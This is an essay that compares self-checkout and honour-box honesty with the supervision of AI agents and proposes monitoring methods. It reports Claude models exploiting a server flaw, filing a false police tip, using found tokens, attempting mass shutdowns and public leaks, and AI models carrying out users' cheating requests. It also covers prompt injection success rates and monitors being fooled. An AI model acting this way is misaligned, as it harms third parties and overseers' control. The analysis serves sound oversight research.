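Across 49 studies of ability tests, with about 100,000 test-takers, people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher without a supervisor than with one (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.31). With a gap of that size, the average unsupervised test-taker would beat about 58% of the supervised ones instead of half. The gap was smaller when the answers were hard to look up, which suggests that some of it comes from people looking up answers.

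The score gap doesn't show how many people cheat. It would be the same if one person in ten cheated and gained two standard deviations, or if everybody gained a fifth of one. It may also have innocent causes. Speth and Burr (2025), in *Impact of proctored examinations on students' performance*, found that pharmacology students scored higher and took longer on unsupervised exams, and thought several factors were probably responsible. Students who take longer at home may be searching their notes, or they may be less rushed. Honest mistakes matter less here than in shops, though some students may misunderstand whether notes are allowed.

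Results from 18 courses at a large university in the American Midwest are more reassuring. Nearly 2,000 students took both unsupervised online exams and in-person exams, and their scores on the two were closely correlated. The correlation would have been weaker if a few students had cheated their way to very high marks. But it would be just as strong if every student had gained five marks online, so the results can't rule out widespread small-scale cheating.

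### Bagels and newspapers

Paul Feldman, an economist in Washington, D.C., left bagels and doughnuts in office snack rooms each morning with a price list and a payment box, which he collected later that day. *An Economist Sells Bagels* (Levitt, 2006) analysed 80,731 of Feldman's deliveries between 1993 and 2005. Customers paid slightly less than 90% of what they owed.

*What the Bagel Man Saw* (Dubner and Levitt, 2004) reports that Feldman collected about 95% of what he was owed when he first sold bagels at the research institute where he worked, and that he attributed the shortfall to oversight. Other offices were paying about 87% by the summer of 2001 and about 89% after the September 11 attacks. If his colleagues' 5% shortfall was all forgetfulness, and other offices were equally forgetful, then forgetfulness accounts for 38% to 45% of the missing money and theft for the rest. This split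 is only rough, because colleagues who saw Feldman in the corridor had a reminder to pay as well as a reason not to steal.

The same office workers almost never took the money itself. Feldman put out about 7,000 cash boxes a year and lost one on average. Eating a bagel without paying evidently didn't feel like stealing to many workers, much as some shoppers consider swapping labels less than theft.

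People were far less honest when buying newspapers in western Austria. A publisher there sells a tabloid from plastic bags in the street, each with a padlocked cash box beside it. Pruckner and Sausgruber (2009), in *Honesty on the Streets*, ran ten of these booths for six days in two towns, put one paper at a time in each bag and checked the box every 40 to 60 minutes. Customers took 120 papers, priced at 60 cents each. Only 41 customers paid anything, and the average payment per paper taken was 8 cents, about 13% of the full price.

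The researchers also varied the notice on the bag. Adding "Stealing a paper is illegal" to the price changed nothing. With "Thank you for being honest", just as many people paid nothing, but those who did pay gave 38 cents on average instead of 16. Each notice had only 13 to 15 paying customers, so the size of that difference is uncertain. Some people probably underpaid because they didn't have the right change, but it is hard to forget to pay when the box hangs beside the paper.

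In a separate survey on Sunday mornings, 39% of 402 customers paid nothing and the average payment was 22 cents. The Sunday paper has more in it, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some buyers noticed the interviewer waiting nearby. *Eyes on social norms* (Brudermann, Bartel and colleagues, 2015) reports a second Austrian trial in which, again, only a minority paid as asked.

Neither seller ever had cashiers to remove. Some companies did remove cashiers from their staff restaurants, and *Bagels at work* reports that payments held steady or even rose at first, then fell until some of the companies reversed the decision. It gives no figures, but the delayed fall is a reason to distrust short trials of self-checkout too, such as Retailer A's 12-week one.

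### A witness or a record?

| Case | Is anyone watching? | Is there an independent record? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | No | Yes, and the employer withholds tax | 1% misreported |
| Other income that a payer reports | No | Yes | 6% misreported |
| Income with little or no outside reporting | No | Hardly any | 55% misreported |
| Bagels in Feldman's own office | Feldman and colleagues, some of the time | Only a total for the office | About 5% unpaid |
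| Bagels in other offices | Colleagues, some of the time | Only a total for the office | 11% to 13% unpaid |
| Street newspapers on weekdays | Passers-by at most | Nobody checks payments | About 87% unpaid |
| Ability tests | Depends on the test | No | Scores 0.20 standard deviations higher when unsupervised |
| Train fares after new gates | More police than before | No, but a barrier | A third fewer riders saw evasion after a year |

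When nobody is watching, adding an outside record cuts the misreporting of income for tax from 55% to 6%, or about ninefold. When there was no record of what each person took, Feldman's absence raised the unpaid share of bagels from 5% to between 11% and 13%, a little over twofold. Students in the coin-flip experiment cheated machines more than people by a similar factor. So the record has the larger effect, although the bagel comparison rests on one man's office, and the tax comparison is between different kinds of income and different people.

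A record can cover more than a witness can. The employer's report covers every payday, whereas a supervisor with twelve machines has about three seconds per customer. A record also deters people. IRS officials told GAO that taxpayers have more reason to be accurate when they know the agency already has the figure. But a record probably has to identify the person to work. Feldman knew to the cent how much each office owed him but not who hadn't paid, so he could only write stern notes or stop delivering.

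Shops use weight checks and cameras at self-checkout to try to build a second record, while an extra supervisor restores only human monitoring. If the tax results carry over, shops should get more from a good second record than from a second supervisor, and the calculation of that supervisor's wages leads to the same conclusion. But a camera that wrongly flags honest shoppers is a much worse record than a wage slip.

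Tax withholding and fare gates work in a third way, by collecting the money before the person receives the income or boards the train. The drop from 6% to 1% in the tax figures fits this explanation, though wages are also simpler to report than most other income.

The presence of a witness or a record doesn't explain why office workers paid for nearly 90% of their bagels and Austrians for 13% of their newspapers. The stakes were small in both cases, at up to a dollar for a bagel and 60 cents for a paper. It isn't clear that price mattered much within the bagel data either. Dubner and Levitt reported that payment rates held steady when Feldman raised his prices and were higher in small offices. Pruckner and Sausgruber describe a later analysis by Levitt as finding that payment rates did change with price and had no link with office size.

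The size of the penalty explains little. Sole proprietors misreport far more than employees, although both face the same tax law. The Austrian publisher stopped monitoring payments in the early 1980s, and as far as the researchers know, nobody has been fined since. A notice about the law was unlikely to frighten customers who had learned that they would not be punished.

Who the customers are and whether they know each other probably matter more. Feldman's customers ate among colleagues they would see again the next day, while the newspaper buyers were alone in the street. In the Sunday survey, people who said they cared what others thought of them were 14 percentage points more likely to pay something. Among those who paid, people willing to cheat on their taxes gave about 13 cents less than similar customers. Some people seem to be consistently honest or dishonest across unattended systems.

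## Do the retail findings carry over to AI agents?

Some of the retail findings carry over to AI agents. People supervise agents about as thinly as shops supervise self-checkout, and problems often come to light months later. Customers may also feel freer to take advantage of an AI than of a person, though the evidence for that is thin. But an agent can repeat an act thousands of times, do more damage than any one shopper, follow instructions planted by a stranger, and go wrong when nobody meant any harm. Unlike a shopper at a till, it also leaves a record of every step.

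An attendant can disappear from an AI system in two ways. An AI can replace the clerk and deal with customers alone, as a self-checkout machine does. Or a person can give an agent a task and stop approving each step. In that case the user is the missing attendant, and the agent works unwatched, like the customer at a self-checkout.

### An AI behind the counter

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety, opened a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. One of Anthropic's Claude models ran the shop under the name Claudius and had to manage stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

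Claudius lost money. When Anthropic described the shop's second phase, it recalled that employees had goaded Claudius into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

A self-checkout machine can't change a price, so a customer who wants to pay less has to cheat, for example by weighing grapes as carrots. Claudius could change prices, so the employees only had to persuade it and had no need to hide anything. Haggling with an AI is even easier to excuse than swapping a label, since the seller agreed to the price. The owner can at least see this kind of loss, because the records show a cube sold below cost but not an item that was never scanned.

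For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set goals and approved strategies. Direct discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Giveaways fell less even though each one cost the shop the item's full price. Because Anthropic changed the model and the management together, it is unclear how much the manager helped. Most before-and-after figures from shops have the same weakness.

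Anthropic's employees are also unusual customers. They knew the shop was an experiment and enjoyed looking for its weak points. Paul Feldman's colleagues paid for about 95% of the bagels they took from another office snack room, but they had nobody to haggle with and had not been invited to test him.

A supermarket could avoid this loss by giving its AI no power over prices. It would still face the risk of customers cheating at an unattended till. The coin-flip experiment by Maréchal and colleagues, in which students lied more to automated systems than to people, is better evidence on that risk than Project Vend.

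### Users who stop reading the prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked permission by default before each command or file change. These prompts interrupt work much as weight alerts do at a self-checkout, except that the user, rather than an attendant, has to clear them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

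Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove they approve them without reading them. If 99% of commands are harmless, a careful reader would approve about 99% of them. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks. But a plan is also more likely to need changing than a single command, so even careful users would reject plans more often than commands.

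An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, an automated check that decides whether to allow each action. Anthropic published the totals and the figures for the two kinds of disagreement, and the other cells in the table below are calculated from those.

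| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Adding a tester to auto mode would have raised its share only to 89.6%. Testers also tended to miss the same commands as auto mode. They blocked 5% of the dangerous commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it stopped.

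Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic says developers answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, so many of them probably block dangerous commands at the lower rate for much of the day. The supervisor with 12 self-checkout machines, who has about three seconds to watch each customer, is in a similar position.

Anthropic sells the product that these results favour, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The article gives no false alarm rate for either side, which matters because a reviewer who blocked every command would score 100%. Even so, the true figure for human review would have to be several times higher to count as good supervision.

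Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions only, auto mode will look safer than it is if the systems flag auto-mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, much as targeted audits of shopping baskets give a misleading error rate.

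### What changes with experience

As people use Claude more, they increasingly let it run without any manual approval, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same study, puts the rate of full automatic approval at about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% among those with 750 or more.

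Part of that rise probably reflects who becomes a heavy user. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have trusted it from the start.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to be moving from a cashier's job, handling every item, to a supervisor's job, stepping in when something looks wrong. Supervising works only while they are watching. The median turn, one stretch of work by the agent, lasts 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier, and few people watch a screen for 45 minutes.

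Many users had already switched off the permission prompts by the summer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule in their settings files that let any shell command run without a prompt, and another 43% had rules that looked narrower but were nearly as broad in practice.

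In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. Auto mode removes the interruption but keeps a check, whereas shops that turned off weight checks lost both. Anthropic's approach is better if the check works as well as its tests suggest.

### Asking a machine to cheat

People can also have an agent cheat for them, which is a new way to be dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people to report ten die rolls and paid them from one cent for each 1 to six cents for each 6. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report them.

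| How the rolls were reported | Participants who were honest | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The participant reported them | 95% | 90% to 98% |
| The participant gave the machine a rule for each number | About 75% | 67% to 81% |
| The participant chose example data to train the machine | About 50% | 43% to 60% |
| The participant set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% | 8% to 19% |

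In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, participants chose the training data from the past reports of an honest player, an occasional cheat and someone who always reported a six. A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results.

The stakes were the same throughout, and only the way of giving instructions changed. Honesty fell most when people could get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can say they never asked for a lie, just as a shopper can blame the barcode. This makes the experiment one of the more direct tests of whether having an excuse makes people more dishonest, which is the least tested explanation for theft at self-checkout.

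Fewer people probably meant to cheat than the 15% honesty rate suggests. The dial had seven settings, and if only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, people choosing at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time. The main findings still held when the researchers measured how far the reports were inflated instead of counting honest people, and when they relabelled the dial. The drop from 95% to 75%, which the researchers had not expected, is harder to dismiss because those participants had to tell the machine exactly what to report.

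The 95% figure also shows that people don't always cheat when no one is watching. But they had little to gain from cheating, since reporting ten sixes paid 60 cents and honest reports paid 35 cents on average. By contrast, students in the coin-flip experiment could make up to 20 francs.

An experiment in which 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for an AI agent is more relevant to today's agents, which people usually instruct in ordinary language. About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask for significantly more of it from the AI. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people intended the AI to declare 82.9% of the income and the human 85.0%. So when the instructions take the same form, people seem almost as reluctant to request cheating from a machine as from a person.

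AI agents carried out requests to cheat fully more often than human agents did. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of these requests, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. By participants' own account, about 15 in every 100 instructions for the die game asked for full cheating. An AI would carry out about 14 of those 15, and people would carry out four to six.

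A clerk can refuse a dishonest boss's orders. Replacing the clerk with an AI agent removes that refusal as well as the clerk's watching, and self-checkout has no equivalent of this loss. The four models in the experiment, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, and current ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, but an operator would have to write a new ban for every task.

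In the coin-flip study, students who had claimed more wins were more likely to choose the web form over a person. Köbis and colleagues expected a similar pattern in their experiment, with more people delegating when the instructions could be vague. It is somewhat reassuring that about half delegated whichever method was offered.

### When the agent goes wrong by itself

Shoppers sometimes break the rules because something gets in their way. In the survey Taylor reported, over half of the people who stole at self-checkout had given up on an item that wouldn't scan. Agents can do something that looks similar, even with no money to gain.

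Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action that Claude models took on real websites. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives an example of each.

| What Claude did | Example |
|---|---|
| Exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server | A university's public tool returned an error, so the model extracted its code and used a flaw to run the calculation on the university's server |
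| Submitted a real form when it should not have | It sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the police |
| Worked around a token or a fee that protected data | It found an access token in the settings file of a local government map site and sent requests straight to the server |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool | It shortened addresses that were too long for the tool to accept |

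Anthropic calls most of this persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given. PyTorchKR relays the company's explanation that models learn much of what they can do by trial and error, with rewards for success. If training mistakenly rewards a shortcut, a model can learn that shortcuts work and use them elsewhere, which is called reward hacking. A shopper who bags an unscannable item saves its price, but Claude had no such gain. The larger penalties that deter thieves therefore have no obvious equivalent for Claude, and Anthropic is changing the training instead.

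Some of the remedy matches the retail advice to make accuracy easier. The company thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if the tasks had stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But it adds that clearer tests can't be the whole answer, because real users give vague instructions every day.

Anthropic found most of the cases in evaluations, where it runs the same task hundreds or thousands of times and so can catch rare behaviour. If a model does something in one run out of 1,000, there is a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 runs. A user who runs the task once will almost never see it, but among a million such users about 1,000 would cause it. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations while it checks its safeguards. It also briefed the White House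 because some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

### Eighty-one days and a stocktake

The false murder tip shows how long an unattended mistake can go unnoticed. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was following an instruction to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one of them, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, it filled in the form the Philadelphia police use to collect tips. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026) dates that call to 7 October, 81 days later.

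Most of the delay before the call was the time Anthropic took to discover the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, citing TechCrunch, writes that this took more than two months, which leaves less than three weeks between the discovery and the call.

| Event | When it happened | When it came to light | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 7 October 2026, when the police heard | 81 days |
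| Break-in to an outside system by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Six to eight months |
| Item lost in a shop that counts its stock once a year | Any day | The next count | Six months on average, 12 at most |

The police tip took about as long to discover as the average loss in a shop that counts its stock a little more than twice a year, and the January break-in took as long as the average loss in a shop that counts once a year. The break-in happened during a cybersecurity test in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation, but the computer was connected to the internet by mistake.

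The two delays have different causes. A shop has no record of a missing item until staff count the shelf. The record of the police tip was complete within moments, and the police website also stored a copy, which was marked as spam and never forwarded to a detective. Nobody looked at the relevant entry in either record for 81 days.

A first search can also miss things, as a spot check of a basket can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that its July search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins, but missed a set of transcripts that included the January case. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read those 9.2 million.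 Complete logs therefore shorten the wait only if software reads most of them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Still, an agent's log shows what the user asked for and what the agent did next, while video of a till rarely shows what a customer intended. In its review of flagged sessions, Anthropic scored the severity of the harm separately from how explicitly the user had requested it, which a shop has no way to do. The log of the Philadelphia tip would show whether a user had planned to mislead the police.

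But logs record what people told an agent to do, not what they hoped it would do. The people who turned the dial towards profit left a record of a business goal. An operator that searched its logs for requests to cheat would catch someone who typed "always report a six" but miss everyone who used the dial this way. Logs also help only an operator that has them, and anyone can download some AI models and run an agent without any company recording its activity.

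Agents also let one person repeat a trick far more often. A shopper who leaves one €2.50 item unscanned on every weekly visit costs the shop €130 a year. If someone found a request that made an AI shopkeeper give away €2.50, a simple program sending it once a second would cost the shop the same amount in 52 seconds. Köbis and colleagues expect the volume of dishonest requests to rise because delegating becomes so easy, even if each person is no more dishonest than before.

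Repeated abuse is also easier to detect. A careless but honest shopper might make ten errors in a row in their own favour by chance, but the odds of 100 in a row are less than one in a trillion. An operator that compares requests from the same account should therefore catch the heaviest abusers most easily. People who spread the same trick over many accounts are harder to catch.

A single loss can also be larger with an AI agent. The average walkaway costs €88, and the loss is limited to what fits in a trolley. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of specialised chips. Auto mode stopped the commands. In another case, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude's fallback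 was to publish the report on a public website. Nobody can reliably take back a leaked document, whereas a shop can recover unpaid goods or write them off.

This changes how much supervision is worth paying for. If one customer in 500 walks away with €88 of goods, the average loss is about 18 cents a visit, too little to justify paying someone to watch. If one agent session in 100,000 did €1 million of damage, the average loss would be €10 a session. Having someone approve every step would still be a poor use of money, because people do it badly, but having someone review the few actions that could do that much damage could easily be worth the cost. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

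Finally, outsiders can take over an agent. A thief at self-checkout can distract the supervisor but can't make other customers steal. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, and an agent that reads them sometimes follows them. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review on and 19.03% with full access. OpenAI has since updated its review, so that comparison may be out of date.

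Zero successes in 720 attempts is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because ten attempts at the same attack tend to succeed or fail together. With 72 different attacks, the result is consistent with up to about 4% of new ones working. Against the Claude models with checks bypassed, 0.09% of attempts succeeded, or about one in 1,100. At that rate, an attacker who planted the instructions on a page that 10,000 such agents read could expect to take over about nine. The attacker would not need to access the users' accounts directly, and the logs would show the harmful actions under the names of those nine innocent users.

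## How should misuse of unattended AI agents be monitored?

An operator should have software check every session and have people read a random sample of the sessions the software lets through. It should also hold the few irreversible actions until a check clears them. The random sample has the strongest case, because without it the operator can't know how much misuse the software misses. AI companies already flag sessions, investigate accounts and ban offenders, but they publish far more about the misuse they catch than about what they miss.

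### What AI companies do now

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from cyberattacks to scams. Anthropic banned the accounts in each case and strengthened its safeguards (Constantin, *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, 2026), and it sometimes shared what it had learned with authorities and other companies. Similarly, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-written social media posts led to a supposed expert institute in Israel, a website of copied academic work and a cluster of Russian accounts, which the company banned.

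Monitoring can therefore catch skilled and patient people. The reports can't show how common misuse is, though, and Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Its report has 37 pages on cyberattacks and four on scams, but those page counts don't indicate how often either happens.

The companies also see only the part of an operation that passes through their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a fake research centre that Russian operators ran in Latin America. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but local staff, who apparently didn't know who employed them, wrote much of what the centre published.

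To see broader patterns, Anthropic uses a system called Clio, which it described in December 2024. Claude writes a short description of each conversation without identifying details, and software groups similar descriptions. Analysts then see the groups instead of the conversations. Clio revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules. It also showed that Anthropic's older filters had wrongly flagged people seeking CV advice and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat.

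Anthropic has published error rates for two kinds of classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or actions into allowed and forbidden. A 2025 paper tested one kind, constitutional classifiers, against requests for help with weapons such as nerve agents, and a January 2026 paper described a new version. The other kind automatically checks Claude Code's actions in auto mode, and Anthropic reported its error rates when describing how it built that mode.

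| Classifier | Harmless use it stopped | Misuse it let through |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons filter, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more refusals on ordinary traffic | 4.4% of artificial attacks, against 86% with no filter |
| Weapons filter, 2026 | 0.05% of ordinary traffic refused | One serious weakness in 1,700 hours of attempted attacks |
| Auto mode, 2026 | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request |

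The 17% is nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The false alarm rates are low, but most alarms can still be wrong because misuse is rare, as with checkout cameras. If one request in 100,000 sought help with a weapon, a filter that refused 0.05% of traffic would refuse about 50 requests to stop that one.

Outsiders have been less impressed with Anthropic's monitoring of the agents it uses itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that these agents posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public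 evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight, so this is an informed judgement rather than a test. Anthropic could have vetoed it, which makes an unfavourable finding more credible. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), in a test METR ran earlier in the year, a researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, though monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once.

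Monitors that depend on what a model writes down may also get worse. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors that use tools to turn a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, monitoring depends mostly on software that checks requests, actions and written reasoning, and on the people who review its alerts.

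### Read some sessions at random

The grocer whose staff re-scanned whole baskets at random found errors about 15 times as often as retailers that relied mostly on partial checks. An operator that counts only what its software flags is in the same position as those retailers. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its own models also missed one, and the company found the overlooked transcripts only while gathering material to share with METR.

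If misuse occurs in a share *p* of sessions, an operator has to read about 3/*p* randomly chosen sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. This follows from the formula for errors in a basket.

| Misuse occurs in | Sessions to read in full | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 session in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
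| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 250,000 hours |

The number of sessions an operator needs to review doesn't depend on how much traffic it has. The figures apply if reviewers recognise misuse whenever they see it. If reviewers spot only half of it, the operator needs to review twice as many sessions.

Finding a case of misuse is much easier than measuring how often misuse occurs. An operator that finds three cases in 3,000 sessions can conclude only that the true rate is between 0.2 and 2.9 per 1,000 sessions. Estimating the rate to within about 30% takes about 43 cases, or 43,000 sessions if the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

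Even a rough estimate of how much misuse the software catches is useful, provided the operator samples sessions the software did not flag. Suppose the software flags 10,000 of a million sessions and reviewers confirm misuse in 4,000 of them. The reviewers then read 3,000 of the other 990,000 sessions and find three more cases. That implies about 990 missed cases, so the software caught roughly 80% of the misuse. The true figure could be as low as 58% or as high as 95%, but without the sample the operator would have no estimate.

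Many classifiers give each session a score, so the operator can learn more from the same amount of reading by sampling more heavily just below the flagging threshold. It might read one in 50 of the sessions that scored just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the other unflagged sessions. Each case of misuse found in the first group would then represent an estimated 50 cases, and each one found in the second group an estimated 1,000.

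A random sample of monitored traffic misses any traffic that never reaches the monitoring system. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters against biological weapons did not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The filters could not flag those chats, and a sample drawn from the filters' logs would have missed them too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists another gap that the company disclosed, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted. Operators can look for such gaps with a kind of stocktake, comparing the number of sessions their servers ran with the number their monitors read. They should do this more than once a year.

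Planted cases can test the software too. Anthropic's widened search found all four break-ins the company already knew about, but a search that finds only 47% of such cases would find all four one time in 20. If an operator planted 59 invented cases and its software found them all, the operator could be fairly confident that the software detects at least 95% of misuse resembling the planted cases.

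Random samples are useful for measuring the misuse that happens every day. The main objection to random review is the labor it takes, and this objection holds for the rarest acts, because reading three million sessions to find one catastrophe is impractical.

### Keep separate counts for small and severe harm

At self-checkout, a missed scan costs about €2.50 and a customer leaving without paying costs €88, and a store can reduce one kind of loss without affecting the other. The gap between minor and serious incidents is far wider with agents, so a single count of incidents is close to useless.

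Suppose an operator records 5,000 minor incidents a year that cost €10 each and two severe ones that cost €1 million each. The next year it records 2,500 minor incidents and three severe ones. Total cost rises by nearly 50%, from €2.05 million to about €3.03 million, even though the number of incidents has halved.

But severe acts are too rare for their yearly count to show whether controls are working, since three cases instead of two could easily be luck. The operator also needs to count near misses, which are common enough to show a trend. Examples include the deletions that auto mode stopped on Anthropic's computing cluster. Near misses may be a poor guide if severe acts have different causes, as they often do when people intend the harm. Someone planning an attack on a power company, for example, probably didn't start by asking for fake product reviews.

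Sorting by severity also fails if reviewers judge each session alone. In a campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025, hackers it linked to the Chinese state split their attacks into small tasks that looked harmless, and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Each task, judged alone, would have been classed as minor misuse or not flagged at all. Reviewers therefore have to identify severe cases by what an account, or a group of linked accounts, did over days or weeks.

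### Check before the step that nobody can undo

An exit gate stops an unpaid basket while the goods are still in the shop, whereas a stock count months later recovers nothing.

Software can flag an agent's misbehaviour much faster than a stock count can reveal missing goods, but the agent may still not be stopped in time. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on an agent that used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. The run ended two and a half hours later. Constantin describes attacks in which some hackers using Claude completed a breach in two to three hours. At that pace, an attacker could finish before anyone stopped the agent, even if a monitor flagged it almost immediately.

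Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rightly treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. A model that causes reversible harm would probably have to try many times, and monitoring only needs to catch it once. If a monitor catches half of all attempts, the chance of missing five in a row is about 3%. But the same monitor would miss half of the acts that do their damage the first time. The operator can therefore monitor most actions after the fact and put a blocking check before the few that delete data without a backup, publish something, move money or change who has access to a system.

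Sometimes the operator can do better by making an agent's actions reversible. If the system keeps deleted files for 30 days and holds large payments for an hour, a slow reviewer is good enough. This is easier than judging each action correctly and immediately. It protects against honest mistakes as much as against misuse, though it doesn't help with leaks.

A common objection to gates is that they inconvenience honest people, and it has some merit for agents. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. If the gate checks only two irreversible actions, the chance falls to 0.8%. This is a strong reason to keep the list of gated actions short.

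Gates also let through things they should stop, as supermarket barriers do when any receipt opens them. Similarly, an agent can get approval for a command with a harmless-sounding name that runs a script nobody has looked at. The check has to cover what the command will do, and software will usually have to do the checking, because people who approve prompts all day hardly read them.

### Let people correct small mistakes, and count the repeats

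Prompts at the till let customers correct an error without anyone deciding whether it was deliberate. Similarly, when auto mode blocks one of Claude's actions, it returns the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it stops the agent and refers the matter to the user.

There is less evidence about how users themselves respond to warnings. Threat reports are about bans, and a company has little reason to write up a customer who read a warning and changed a request. The false alarms found with Clio suggest that many flagged people have done nothing wrong. A message that names the problem and lets them rephrase delays them by a few seconds, while they can lose their work if their account is suspended.

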